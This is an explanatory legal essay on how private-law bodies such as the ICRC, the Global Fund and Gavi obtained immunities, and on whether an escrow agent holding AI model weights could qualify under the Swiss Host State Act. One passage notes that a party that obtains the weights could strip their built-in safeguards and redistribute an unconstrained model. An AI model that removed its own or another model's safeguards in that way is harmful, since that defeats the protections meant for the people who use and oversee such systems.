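# Legal immunity for non-treaty and hybrid international bodies, and whether an escrow agent for AI weights could obtain it

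## What immunity protects a custodian from, and who normally has it

Privileges and immunities are legal exemptions that a state grants to an organisation and its staff. For example, Swiss police may not enter the United Nations' Geneva offices without its consent, and nobody can sue it in a Swiss court unless it agrees. Organisations that states create by treaty normally have this kind of protection. Bodies founded under private law, such as associations and foundations, normally do not, but individual governments have granted it to a few, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. An immunity legally binds only the state that grants it, and it does not physically prevent anyone from violating it.

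Lawyers usually discuss these exemptions in connection with diplomacy, aid and public health. They also bear on the newer problem of where to keep a copy of an advanced AI model so that no single government can withhold or take it.

### Weights and weight escrow

The weights of an AI model are the numerical parameters that training produces, and a large model has billions of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently. Most customers of the leading companies never hold the weights. They send queries to the developer's servers, and the developer can stop answering. Under weight escrow, a developer would deposit a copy of the weights with a third party, the escrow agent, which would release it only on conditions the parties had agreed in advance, such as the developer's bankruptcy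 or a cut-off of service to a country that was promised access.

A cut-off of that sort happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter barring all foreign nationals from the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and gave no specifics of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

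In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from the episode that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from its allies. They compare it with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny the civilian GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because US assurances were never fully credible.

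A state that reasons this way will prefer weights to a subscription. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership of allied states and companies for building frontier AI. It says that participants may want the trained weights themselves, and suggests sending them to licensed entities in each country. Under escrow, the developer concedes less, because the beneficiary gets nothing until the agreed event occurs.

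But escrow also moves the beneficiary's worry from the developer's government to the government hosting the escrow agent. The host government might side with the developer and block the release, or it might want the model for itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could make promises about AI believable by placing resources in escrow, notes that whoever controls the escrow might destroy the deposit, and that a state with powerful AI might steal it back. The host government has much of that control regardless of the contract, because its police can enter the building.

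The depositor has its own reason to fear the host. Many of a model's safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version. A court can order the return of a copied file, but nobody can check that no other copy remains.

### What a host can do to an ordinary custodian

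A company or foundation that stores something for others is subject to the law of the place where it operates. For a custodian of weights that law typically gives the host seven instruments:

- A court, or in some countries an agency acting alone, can issue a subpoena that obliges the custodian to hand over data or to testify about it.
- Police with a warrant can search the premises and copy the drives.
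- A court can grant an injunction against release while a lawsuit runs. A developer with second thoughts could ask for one, and so could its creditors.
- Prosecutors can seize the hardware as evidence, and a creditor with a judgment against the custodian can have its property attached.
- A regulator can order the custodian to withhold, alter or delete what it holds.
- The government can put the custodian or the beneficiary under sanctions, after which banks and suppliers must stop dealing with it.
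- A court or supervisory authority can dissolve the custodian, and a liquidator then takes charge of its assets.

An injunction or a regulatory order may be the greater danger to a beneficiary, because either can defeat the escrow without anyone touching a server. Delay alone does damage, because a beneficiary that won its lawsuit after eighteen months would receive a badly outdated model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated network attack as the best model from eighteen months earlier.

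US export control law shows how quickly the regulatory order can come. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Exporting them to any destination would have required a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a new rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

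Its removal does not make an American escrow agent safe. Rozenshtein explains that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. He thinks the June 2026 order probably rested on this power. In his view, using it against remote access to a running model stretched the law, but export control applies most clearly to the weights themselves. An escrow agent in the United States could therefore receive such a letter on the day a foreign beneficiary asked for its copy of the weights.

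### Swift and the US Treasury

The best-known example of a private custodian in this position is Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) sets out the facts. Swift served about 7,800 financial institutions and stored messages for 124 days at two operations centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on Swift in the United States for records in bulk, including those of European transactions, without naming individual suspects. The Treasury kept the records in a "black box" and searched them for leads on terrorism. Swift informed its oversight committee, which included the National Bank of Belgium, but did not inform its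 clients.

Newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006, as *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* recounts. That September, the Belgian Privacy Commission concluded that Swift faced conflicting American and European law and had made substantial errors of judgement in complying with the subpoenas. Swift (2006) replied that the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory and had reached only a subset of its messages. After a longer review, the commission accepted much of this position. According to Swift (2008), it found that the cooperative had been obliged to comply in the United States and was in line with Belgian data protection law.

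Swift then changed where it stored messages. According to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, messages between European institutions have passed only through its European centres since early 2010, and any archived copies stay there. A subpoena served on the American centre therefore cannot reach them. The Treasury can still obtain some European data, because an agreement between the European Union and the United States, in force since 1 August 2010, requires Swift to answer binding requests for data in its European centre as well. The agreement excludes messages in the euro payments scheme SEPA. The American centre continues to receive subpoenas.

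Belgian immunity would not have protected Swift from the subpoenas, because they took effect under American law at an American site. Only a grant of immunity from the United States could have barred them. Moving the data protected it until the European Union agreed to hand some of it over. Swift could negotiate over which messages the Treasury received and how it searched them, and the banks went on using the network throughout. A custodian of weights has less room for such compromises, because a government that obtains one complete set of weights has the whole deposit.

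### The protections that matter to a custodian

Four protections provide most of the defence against the host's instruments. One is inviolability, which bars the host's officials from entering, searching or taking protected premises, archives or property. Article II of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) forbids search and confiscation of the organisation's property wherever it is and whoever holds it. Protection for property held by others would matter to an escrow agent that rented space on another company's servers.

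Immunity from legal process stops lawsuits, subpoenas and injunctions. Immunity from enforcement is a separate protection. Under the 1946 Convention, an organisation that agrees to let a court hear a case has not agreed to let anyone seize its property afterwards. An escrow agent might want to use this separation to accept a tribunal's authority over disputes about release while protecting the drives that hold the weights from seizure.

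A custodian needs free communication because it releases the weights by sending a very large file, or a drive, to somebody abroad. A host state that intercepts the transfer defeats the escrow, even if it never enters the custodian's premises. The 1946 Convention forbids censorship of official communications and allows the organisation to use codes, couriers and sealed bags.

Staff need some protection as well, since a host that cannot search the server room might instead put pressure on the engineer who holds the decryption key. They do not need full diplomatic status. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Privileges & immunities*, about 2,200 of some 22,700 international officials in Geneva have it. Most of the others have immunity only for acts in the course of their duties, which would include guarding a key. However, the head of the organisation must waive a staff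 member's immunity if it would hinder justice and waiving it would not harm its purpose.

The same guide lists exemptions from tax, customs duties and Swiss social security, along with residence cards that replace visas and special number plates for cars. A custodian could keep its promises without nearly all of these. The department justifies the tax exemption on the grounds that a host should not enrich itself from member states' contributions to an organisation, which hardly applies to an agent funded by depositors' fees. Customs is a partial exception, because the 1946 Convention lifts export restrictions, as well as duties, on articles that the United Nations sends abroad for official use. The Convention predates AI weights, so it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as an article.

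### Why treaty-based organisations have immunity

Immunity is usually justified by functional need, meaning that an organisation should have the immunities its work requires and no more. An organisation with many member states cannot serve them all if the member that hosts it can read its files or freeze its accounts. The 1946 Convention begins by citing this principle from Article 105 of the UN Charter, which grants the United Nations the privileges and immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". Section 14 applies it to the representatives of member states, who receive immunity to protect the independent exercise of their functions and not for their personal benefit.

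Functional need explains why states agree to immunity, but the duty to grant it comes from their agreement, and each state takes on that duty separately. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* records that Australia acceded in 1949 and Angola in 1990, and it marks the parties that attached reservations. Switzerland did not join the United Nations until 2002, so it had no duties as a member in 1946 and instead concluded a headquarters agreement with the UN that year. Such an agreement is always the basic document for an international organisation in Switzerland, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Regime of privileges and immunities*. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that the 1946 Convention and the 1947 convention for the UN's specialised agencies have often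 served as models when a government invites a new intergovernmental organisation to set up its headquarters.

A private-law body starts with no immunity. It is created under the host state's civil code and is subject to the host's courts and regulators from the day it is formed. No other state is a member, so no state has promised the others not to interfere with it. Doing international work does not change this. For example, non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the United Nations can take part in some UN meetings, but that status does not make them immune from search warrants.

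An escrow agent could argue strongly that its function requires immunity, because an escrow that the host country can open or block is of little use to anyone else. Swift could have made a similar argument about its payment network, which banks in some 200 countries share. This argument gives a government a reason to grant immunity, but until one does, the private body has no more protection than any other local company.

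### Copying, and other states

Even a generous grant of immunity does not physically secure the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, warns that building security that can keep out the most capable states could take many years. A host that copied an immune organisation's files would break its commitment, but the organisation might never find out. In 2013 the Dutch and Belgian data protection authorities opened an inquiry after press reports that American intelligence services had gained direct access to Swift's data, outside the 2010 agreement (*European data protection authorities investigate bank data security*, 2013). If the allegations were true, the negotiated procedure had not kept the services out.

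Immunity granted by the host state also leaves the developer's government free to act. Suppose Switzerland granted an escrow agent in Geneva every immunity the United Nations has there. The United States could still forbid an American company to deposit its weights, or to update the deposit when a better model came out. It could also sanction the beneficiary. And if the agent kept a backup in an American data centre without a grant of immunity from the United States, a subpoena could reach the backup, as the Treasury's subpoenas reached Swift.

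## How the ICRC, the Global Fund and Gavi obtained international status

The ICRC, the Global Fund and Gavi, which finances vaccination in poor countries, all began without a founding treaty. All three now have headquarters agreements with Switzerland. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (2025) puts them in the same category as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the physics laboratory CERN. They reached it by different routes:

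| | ICRC | Global Fund | Gavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1863 | 2002 | 2000 |
| First legal form | Swiss association | Swiss foundation | Unincorporated alliance hosted by UNICEF, plus a US foundation |
| Early backing | Requests from governments, later the Geneva Conventions | UN General Assembly declaration | Grant from the Gates Foundation |
| Swiss agreement signed | 19 March 1993 | 13 December 2004 | 23 June 2009 |

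### The ICRC

Private individuals founded the ICRC as an association under Swiss law. Debuf (2016), an ICRC legal adviser, writes in *Tools to do the job* that the organization at first worked on its own initiative, though often at the request of governments. States later gave it official functions, which the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977 now set out. It protects and assists victims of armed conflict, promotes respect for the laws of war and acts as a neutral intermediary between the warring parties.

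States assigned this work to the ICRC without taking control of the organisation. Its governing body consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves. According to Debuf, no state ever suggested that governments should run the ICRC, since a committee of private citizens helps it be and appear neutral.

For decades the United Nations classed the ICRC with non-governmental organisations and gave it only consultative status. On 16 October 1990 the General Assembly made it an observer, citing its role under the Geneva Conventions. More than 130 states sponsored the resolution. The Italian delegate, who introduced it, warned that it could not serve as a precedent for non-governmental organisations, and the Indian and American delegates said much the same. Debuf still counts three more non-governmental bodies that became observers by 2009: the International Federation of Red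 Cross and Red Crescent Societies, the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Olympic Committee.

In Article 1 of the *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* (1993), the Swiss government "recognizes the international juridical personality" of the ICRC and refers to its functions under the Conventions and Protocols. A body with international legal personality can hold rights and duties under international law, for example by concluding treaties. The word "recognizes" suggests that Switzerland was acknowledging a personality the ICRC already had. The same article recognises the ICRC's legal capacity in Switzerland, which it needs for ordinary business such as signing contracts. Later articles grant the immunities. The ICRC also remains a Swiss association for administrative purposes, so it has two legal statuses in its home country.

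The United States extended its immunities statute to the ICRC in 1988, before Switzerland, the ICRC's home country, acted. By April 2015 the ICRC had immunities in 103 countries, 95 through status agreements and eight through domestic legislation.

Some legislatures took care not to extend the ICRC's privileges to other organisations. A 2003 French Senate report described them as an exception that no other non-governmental organisation could claim. In 2013 Australia added a separate section for the ICRC to its immunities statute, because a wider definition of "international organisation" might have accidentally included others. Earlier recognition of the ICRC also helped it gain further recognition. Haiti's 2005 decree justified the ICRC's immunities by citing its role under the laws of war, its observer status at the United Nations and its treatment by two international criminal courts.

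### The Simić decision

One of those courts had upheld a privilege that does not depend on a grant from any host state. In the case against Blagoje Simić and four others, prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wanted to call a former ICRC employee who was willing to testify. The ICRC objected, arguing that governments and warring parties would stop admitting its staff to prisons and camps if those staff might later testify about what they saw. The prosecutors wanted the judges to decide case by case, and thought protective measures for the testimony could meet the ICRC's concern.

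The ICTY trial chamber in *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* (1999) excluded the evidence on 27 July 1999. The two judges in the majority reasoned that because states had given the ICRC its functions by treaty, the treaties must also give it the means to carry them out. They counted confidentiality among those means, because the ICRC enters places of detention only with the consent of whoever runs them, and that consent depends on trust. They concluded that every party to the Geneva Conventions had taken on an obligation to keep the ICRC's information out of judicial proceedings.

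That covered the states that had ratified the Conventions, but the tribunal was not a state, so the judges needed a rule of customary international law, meaning one that states follow because they regard it as legally binding. They found one in the ratification of the Conventions by 188 states, together with how states had treated the ICRC. The ICRC had consistently kept its staff from testifying since the Second World War, and its headquarters agreements contained provisions to the same effect.

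After finding that the rule existed, the majority refused to balance it against the interests of justice. This gave the ICRC more protection than a test it had itself proposed, which would have allowed a court to admit the evidence if the crimes were of the utmost gravity, the prosecution could not make its case without it, and the testimony would not harm the ICRC's work.

Judge David Hunt agreed with the result but doubted that the protection was absolute. He pointed out that the headquarters agreements dealt with national courts. The first international criminal court of this kind came almost half a century after the Conventions, and he thought it "an enormous step" to assume that states had meant to bind such courts as well. He also asked what should happen if only an ICRC employee could prove an accused person's innocence. Hunt would have let the court weigh the competing interests in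 each case, although he expected the ICRC to lose only rarely. His objection is serious because the majority had little evidence of what states thought about international courts in particular.

States then settled the matter for the International Criminal Court in September 2002 by adopting Rule 73, which protects information that the ICRC obtained in its work, including the testimony of past and present staff. If the judges consider the information very important, they must consult the ICRC, but it can still refuse disclosure in writing. The rule does not cover the ICRC's public statements, or the same evidence if someone else obtained it independently.

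Another organisation cannot get this privilege just by promising its clients confidentiality. The majority derived the right from functions that nearly every state had assigned to the ICRC by name in treaties, and from decades of state practice towards the ICRC specifically. The Global Fund and Gavi have no comparable treaty, and a custodian of AI weights would not have one either, even if it badly needed its depositors' trust. The privilege is also fairly narrow, since *Simić* concerned evidence in court and did not decide whether police could search a building or a regulator could block a transfer.

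### The Global Fund

The Global Fund had political backing before it had a legal form, and none of that backing came through a treaty. Aziz (2009), in *Privileges and Immunities of Global Public-Private Partnerships*, traces the fund to April 2001, when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed such a fund at an African summit in Abuja. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in June, and the Group of Eight governments announced the fund in July.

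About 40 representatives of governments, non-governmental organisations, companies and UN agencies negotiated the Global Fund's design. Some wanted complete independence from existing organisations, and Aziz cites research that found open hostility to the UN system in the talks. The Fund was founded in 2002 as a non-profit foundation under the Swiss Civil Code. *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government* (2004) says this form was chosen so that the Fund could work "quickly, flexibly and innovatively".

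The foundation form also let private members vote. As Aziz describes the board in 2009, it had 20 voting members and four without a vote. The voting members formed two blocks of ten:

- The donor block had eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations.
- The implementer block had seven seats for developing countries and three for non-governmental organisations.

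The board was supposed to seek consensus first. If that failed, a motion needed two-thirds of each ten-member block, which meant seven votes. Governments could therefore pass a motion without any private support if all seven developing-country members and at least seven of the eight donor governments agreed. The private members could not block a motion by themselves, because a veto took four votes in the same block and they had two in one and three in the other. Each non-state member had one vote, as each government did, and Aziz calls their participation equal, but governments held 15 of the 20 votes.

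Private-law status left the Global Fund exposed to lawsuits. In 2003 its secretariat identified three main risks: claims against the money the World Bank held for it, against its other property, and against its board members and staff. Such claims were plausible for an organisation that paid for medicines. Aziz mentions a 2004 article in *The Lancet* that accused the Fund and WHO of "medical malpractice" for supporting ineffective malaria drugs. UNICEF had already lost a case in India over the deaths of children who had received vitamin A supplements.

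At first the Global Fund relied on other organisations' immunities. WHO supplied its secretariat, and the World Bank held its grant money in trust. Aziz explains that this was the available solution because nobody had yet extended such immunities to a body like the Fund. The arrangement was awkward because the secretariat's staff answered both to WHO and to a board with private members. The founders had also planned for only 12 to 15 professionals and some support staff, but by 2009 the secretariat had about 370 people.

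On 6 June 2003 the Global Fund's board adopted decision GF/B05/DP15 (*Legal Status Update*, 2003). The board asked the Swiss authorities to consider immunities equivalent to those of an international organisation, and the secretariat to seek improvements to the arrangement with WHO. It also wanted to know what would follow if the Fund became an intergovernmental organisation, including how private companies and non-governmental organisations could keep a strong role in running it. A treaty would have given the Fund a conventional claim to immunity, but the Fund might have lost the kind of board its founders had wanted.

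The choice became less pressing on 13 December 2004, eighteen months after the board's request, when Switzerland signed a headquarters agreement giving the foundation privileges and immunities similar to those of international organisations. The Fund by then supported about 300 programmes in 130 countries, with an initial value of more than $3 billion. In its announcement, it argued that the nature and scale of this work gave it legal needs similar to those of international organisations, and that the Swiss government had recognised this by approving the agreement. The United States later granted the Fund immunities by executive order.

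The Global Fund needed immunity largely as a precaution. A Fund lawyer told Aziz that, as of December 2008, nobody had ever taken the Fund or its officials to a national court. So a body can obtain immunity without first showing that a lawsuit has disrupted its work. But when the Fund argued for immunity, it had a public mandate, billions of dollars in grants and many governments on its board.

### Gavi

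Gavi started in 2000 with a grant from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, according to Burci (2009) in *Public/Private Partnerships in the Public Health Sector*. It was an alliance hosted by UNICEF, with no legal personality of its own. Because companies wanted tax deductions for their donations, a separate Gavi Fund operated as a foundation in the United States.

Running two bodies for one purpose became impractical. After a decision in 2004 to bring them together, their boards met jointly and appointed the same person to head both secretariats. A review that began in 2006 led to their merger into one Swiss foundation, which took effect on 1 January 2009 and ended UNICEF's hosting.

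The Swiss government and Gavi signed their headquarters agreement on 23 June 2009. According to the Permanent Mission of Switzerland, it applied from 1 January, so the new foundation formally had its immunities from its first day. Switzerland has also backdated agreements with treaty organisations. Its 1955 agreement with the World Meteorological Organization took effect from December 1951.

Gavi could move faster partly because the Global Fund, also a public-private health foundation, already had a headquarters agreement. Switzerland had also passed a statute on granting international status, the Host State Act, and Gavi planned to seek its status under it. Gavi had also become a substantial financial institution. A related scheme sold bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges and raised almost $2 billion in three issues between 2006 and 2009.

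Commercial interests on Gavi's board did not prevent the agreement. Burci notes that Gavi reserved two seats for vaccine manufacturers, which GlaxoSmithKline and the Serum Institute of India then held. Both had an obvious interest in how Gavi spent its money. Burci writes that many partnerships had adopted conflict-of-interest policies but largely let members assess themselves. A private escrow agent with AI developers on its board would also face criticism over conflicts of interest, but Gavi's case shows that these need not prevent an agreement, at least where governments and donors also supervise the organisation.

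### Where legal personality comes from

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of these agreements. Some hold that an organisation can acquire international personality through its functions and recognition by states, and that a headquarters agreement then confirms it. Others hold that a body founded under private law has only the status that each host state gives it.

Debuf takes the first position and derives the ICRC's personality directly from its treaty mandate. As evidence, Debuf points out that the ICRC concludes treaties, conducts diplomatic relations and makes claims in its own name, as it did at the ICTY. The argument from treaties is a little circular, because a status agreement between a state and the ICRC counts as a treaty only if the ICRC can already make treaties. But 95 governments have signed such agreements, and their conduct is itself evidence. The international lawyer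 Malcolm Shaw, whom Debuf quotes, likewise says that personality can come from treaty provisions combined with recognition or acquiescence.

Burci, who was WHO's legal counsel but wrote in a personal capacity, describes health partnerships in the second way. He includes the Global Fund and Gavi among those organised as separate entities under national law, and says that their actual status depends on that law or on their arrangements with the host country. Newton, writing as the Fund's legal counsel in *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria*, goes further and says that the Fund required a wider, less state-centred idea of an international organisation, and that international law as a whole is moving that way.

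Debuf and Burci may both be right, since they write about different bodies. The ICRC's history also supports each view on a different point. *Simić* is hard to explain if everything depends on the host state, because the tribunal was not a host state and had granted the ICRC nothing. It inferred a right from the ICRC's functions and the conduct of states. But in national courts the same functions did not bring immunity automatically. The US State Department refused for several years to treat the ICRC as an international organisation, until Congress and the president changed its status. *UK acts to protect ICRC's confidential conflict work from legal threats* (Merrick, 2024) reports that twenty attempts to obtain the ICRC's information through the courts prompted British legislation to protect it. Debuf accepts the distinction, and treats international personality and domestic privileges as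 matters for two separate legal orders.

The Global Fund offers a cleaner test of whether functions and general recognition are enough to secure immunity, because its work stayed the same when it lost WHO's protection at the end of 2008. Once the arrangement with WHO ended, Fund staff who travelled outside Switzerland and the United States could no longer rely on WHO's immunities. The Fund then set out to obtain immunities in more countries, which suggests that its functions and recognition were not enough. In the meantime it relied on contracts in which grant recipients promised to try to keep the money free of tax and to compensate the Fund if somebody sued it. Aziz suspects that compliance was patchy where a recipient had little influence with its government.

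Gavi fits Burci's account even better. It had done much the same work since 2000, but the Swiss foundation's separate immunities date from its agreement with Switzerland. No treaty had assigned it functions from which a court could reason as the judges did in *Simić*. A new private body should expect to be in Gavi's position and have to negotiate its status one country at a time.

That leaves open which private bodies deserve such a grant. Aziz starts from the objection that, without a founding treaty, states have not agreed on a purpose against which to measure what the body needs. Immunity also prevents people harmed by the organisation from seeking a remedy in court, and no electorate chose its private board members.

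Aziz would still allow immunities under two conditions. First, the body should have a public-interest mandate that originates in a collective political commitment by states, which can partly substitute for a treaty. Second, it should have internal controls like those administrative law requires of public authorities, such as published decisions, an independent inspector and a say for the people affected. The Global Fund meets the first condition through the General Assembly's declaration, and Aziz finds parallels to the second in its inspector-general, its partnership forum and its unusually informative website. Gavi is a harder case under the first condition because it began with a private grant, but Switzerland still concluded an agreement with it.

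Aziz thinks that even a body that qualifies should not receive the full range of privileges and immunities. In countries where the Fund pays for programmes, courts could still decide whether it was liable, but successful claimants would be paid from a separate reserve and could not seize grant money. Aziz sees still less reason for blanket immunity in donor countries. Switzerland and the United States had nonetheless given the Fund the full range, including immunity from suit, tax exemption and inviolable premises.

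## Qualifying for status under the Swiss Host State Act

Gavi was among the first bodies to obtain immunities after the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) came into force on 1 January 2008. The Act lists 13 kinds of organisation that may receive immunities, from embassies to arbitration tribunals. An applicant must meet four general requirements and, in most cases, further conditions for its own category. An applicant that meets them all still has no right to immunities.

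The Swiss government, the Federal Council, gave its reasons for the Act in a dispatch to parliament, the *Message relatif à la loi fédérale sur les privilèges, les immunités* (2006). It had concluded its agreements with the ICRC and the Global Fund under a federal decree of 1955, but new kinds of international body kept appearing and it was reaching the limits of its powers. It also worried about competition from cities such as Bonn, The Hague and Montreal, which began to court international organisations in the early 1990s. Geneva had almost no rivals before then. The government argued that if Switzerland could not host the new partnerships between governments, charities and companies, organisations already in Geneva might leave to join them elsewhere.

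When the government consulted cantons, parties and interest groups in 2006, only the Swiss People's Party opposed the bill, which it thought would needlessly widen the range of beneficiaries. Competition from other host states and cities is still a concern, and the Swiss Federal Council describes it as growing in its dispatch on host-state policy for 2026–2029. An attractive applicant therefore has some bargaining power.

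### The four general requirements

Article 6 requires every applicant to have its headquarters or a branch in Switzerland, or at least to carry out activities there. The dispatch explains that a Swiss grant has effect only on Swiss territory. It gives the example of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which has its seat in Rome but regularly holds meetings in Switzerland. A custodian that kept its servers in Switzerland would easily meet this requirement.

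The applicant's purposes must also be non-profit and of international utility. This excludes companies that distribute profits to their members, and bodies such as political parties that deal with one country's internal affairs. An organisation may still earn money if the income serves its non-profit purpose. The United Nations, for example, sells publications at its Geneva offices and issues postage stamps.

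The dispatch uses criteria from Swiss tax law to decide what counts as non-profit. The criteria are whether a body's statutes irrevocably commit its assets to a public purpose and whether the body actually uses them for that purpose. A foundation that plans to apply should therefore include this commitment in its statutes from the start.

Article 6 also requires activity in international relations. The dispatch says only that this follows from having an internationally useful purpose, so the requirement probably excludes few bodies with such a purpose.

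Finally, the applicant's presence must be "of special interest to Switzerland". According to the dispatch, this interest can be political or can arise directly from the applicant's activities, which gives the government wide discretion. The criteria are public, but an applicant cannot predict from them whether the government will want it in Switzerland, although the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Host State Act* describes the law as making host-state policy "more transparent, predictable and attuned to Switzerland's interests".

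### Three categories open to a private body

A body without a founding treaty can try to qualify as an international institution, a quasi-governmental international organisation or an "other international body". The Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), which implements the Act, sets a different range of immunities for each.

Article 7 of the Act covers international institutions. To qualify, an institution must have structures similar to those of an intergovernmental organisation, perform governmental functions or functions that states typically assign to such an organisation, and enjoy international recognition. This recognition can come from, for example, a treaty, a resolution of an intergovernmental organisation, or a policy document agreed by several states. The policy document is the easiest to obtain because no parliament has to ratify it.

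The dispatch lists the ICRC, the Red Cross federation, the Global Fund and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) as international institutions. It also says that an international institution should have a general assembly of the parties among its organs. The ICRC and the Global Fund seem not to fit that description, because a committee of Swiss citizens governs the ICRC and a board of 20 voting members governed the Global Fund. Both bodies' agreements predate the Act, so the government may simply have placed existing beneficiaries in the nearest category, and it may not be as lenient with a new applicant.

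International institutions can receive everything the Act lists: inviolable premises, property and archives, immunity from lawsuits and enforcement, free communication, and exemption from taxes and customs duties. Under the Ordinance, they receive all of these unless they agree to less.

Article 8 covers quasi-governmental international organisations. Most of their members must be states, public-law organisations or entities that perform governmental functions. They must also have structures like those of an intergovernmental organisation and operate in at least two states. They usually take the form of a Swiss association, in which states and private members can have equal rights. According to the dispatch, they are funded mostly with public money and do work that states would otherwise have to do.

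These organisations are close to governments but receive the weakest protection. Before the Act, Switzerland signed agreements with them that dealt mainly with tax. By 2001 it had signed five, with the airline association IATA, the nature conservation union IUCN, the World Anti-Doping Agency, Airports Council International and the aviation telecommunications company SITA, whose agreement has since ended. The dispatch suggested that future grants might add immunity from lawsuits and enforcement, but the Ordinance, which followed a year later, did not include this immunity. It offers inviolable archives, exemption from direct and indirect taxes, and freedom to hold and move funds. Members of the governing board may receive immunity for their official acts, but the organisation can still be sued.

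Article 14 allows the government to protect any "other international body" by way of exception. The applicant must meet four conditions:

- It works closely with states, or with intergovernmental organisations or international institutions based in Switzerland, on tasks that are normally theirs.
- It plays a key role in an important area of international relations.
- It has wide international recognition.
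- Immunities would contribute substantially to its mandate.

The government wanted this category because it could not foresee what forms international cooperation would take. It expected the new partnerships mainly in public health, where neither states nor intergovernmental organisations could raise enough money alone. It also promised restraint, as several participants in the consultation had asked. The dispatch says that the privileges should be as limited as possible and meet a real need. The partnership would receive immunity, but the companies and charities taking part would not.

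The Ordinance is more generous and allows other international bodies to receive everything in the Act's catalogue. When deciding how much to grant, the government considers the body's structure, its links with the states or organisations it works with, its role in international relations and its prominence. The government can therefore give an Article 14 body as much protection as an international institution, but the body has to justify each part of that protection.

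The dispatch reserves Article 14 for bodies that do not fit the other definitions. An association that recruits a majority of government members to look more official might therefore become a quasi-governmental organisation and lose its chance of immunity from suit. A foundation probably avoids this problem because it has a board and no members, although according to the dispatch, quasi-governmental organisations are occasionally foundations.

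### Why most non-governmental organisations cannot apply

Article 24(4) excludes international non-governmental organisations from the Act's privileges and immunities. They may still receive subsidies. Other Swiss laws may also give them tax exemption and an easier procedure for hiring foreign staff, but none of these benefits would protect their files from a court or the police.

Article 25 defines the excluded group as Swiss associations and foundations that have an international membership, are genuinely active in several states, and serve a charitable or public purpose. They must also cooperate with an intergovernmental organisation or international institution, and their presence must be of special interest to Switzerland.

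Many successful applicants could fit most of that description. Legal form does not distinguish them from the excluded organisations, because Switzerland has granted immunities to both associations and foundations. Public benefit and Switzerland's special interest do not distinguish them either, since they are found in both groups.

An "other international body" differs from a non-governmental organisation most clearly in its work. It must carry out tasks that normally belong to states or their organisations, and must do so together with them. For a non-governmental organisation, the Act requires only some form of cooperation, such as observer status. An applicant that relies on observer status therefore shows that it resembles the excluded non-governmental organisations. A government's written request to perform a specific task would be better evidence.

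The dispatch adds that non-governmental organisations usually have private members and funding, and tend to keep their distance from states to protect their independence. The Federal Council can weigh these traits as it likes, because they are descriptions and not legal conditions. It insisted that Article 14 was not meant to give non-governmental organisations a privileged status. But since nobody has a right to be granted status, the government largely decides which organisations are excluded.

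### Who has qualified

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *List of the Organizations with which Switzerland has concluded an Agreement* (updated 18 February 2026) contains 19 agreements signed since the Act came into force. One is with NATO's Geneva office and another is with the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty. The other 17 are with bodies not created by treaty, or about one a year.

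Seven of the 17 work on health or nutrition, including Gavi and Medicines for Malaria Venture, so the government's forecast about public health was largely right. But others set electrical standards, mediate in conflicts or protect cultural heritage in war zones, and one, the Fund for the Afghan People, holds contested state assets. The list includes dates and legal references but no categories, so it does not show how many grants of status relied on Article 14.

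The Medicines Patent Pool received its agreement on 12 February 2018, after about eight years of work. It obtains licences from companies that hold patents on medicines for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis, and sublicenses them to makers of generic drugs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council concludes privileges and immunities agreement with Medicines Patent Pool* (2018) cites the importance of the Pool's tasks and its "major role" in international public health, wording that closely follows Article 14. The Pool resembles a weight escrow agent more than any other beneficiary does, since both are intermediaries between companies that own a technology and people who need it.

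ICoCA, an association that oversees a code of conduct for private security companies, followed in 2019. ICoCA (2019) describes the agreement as a guarantee of its independence, which matters because the association judges companies and deals with the governments that hire them.

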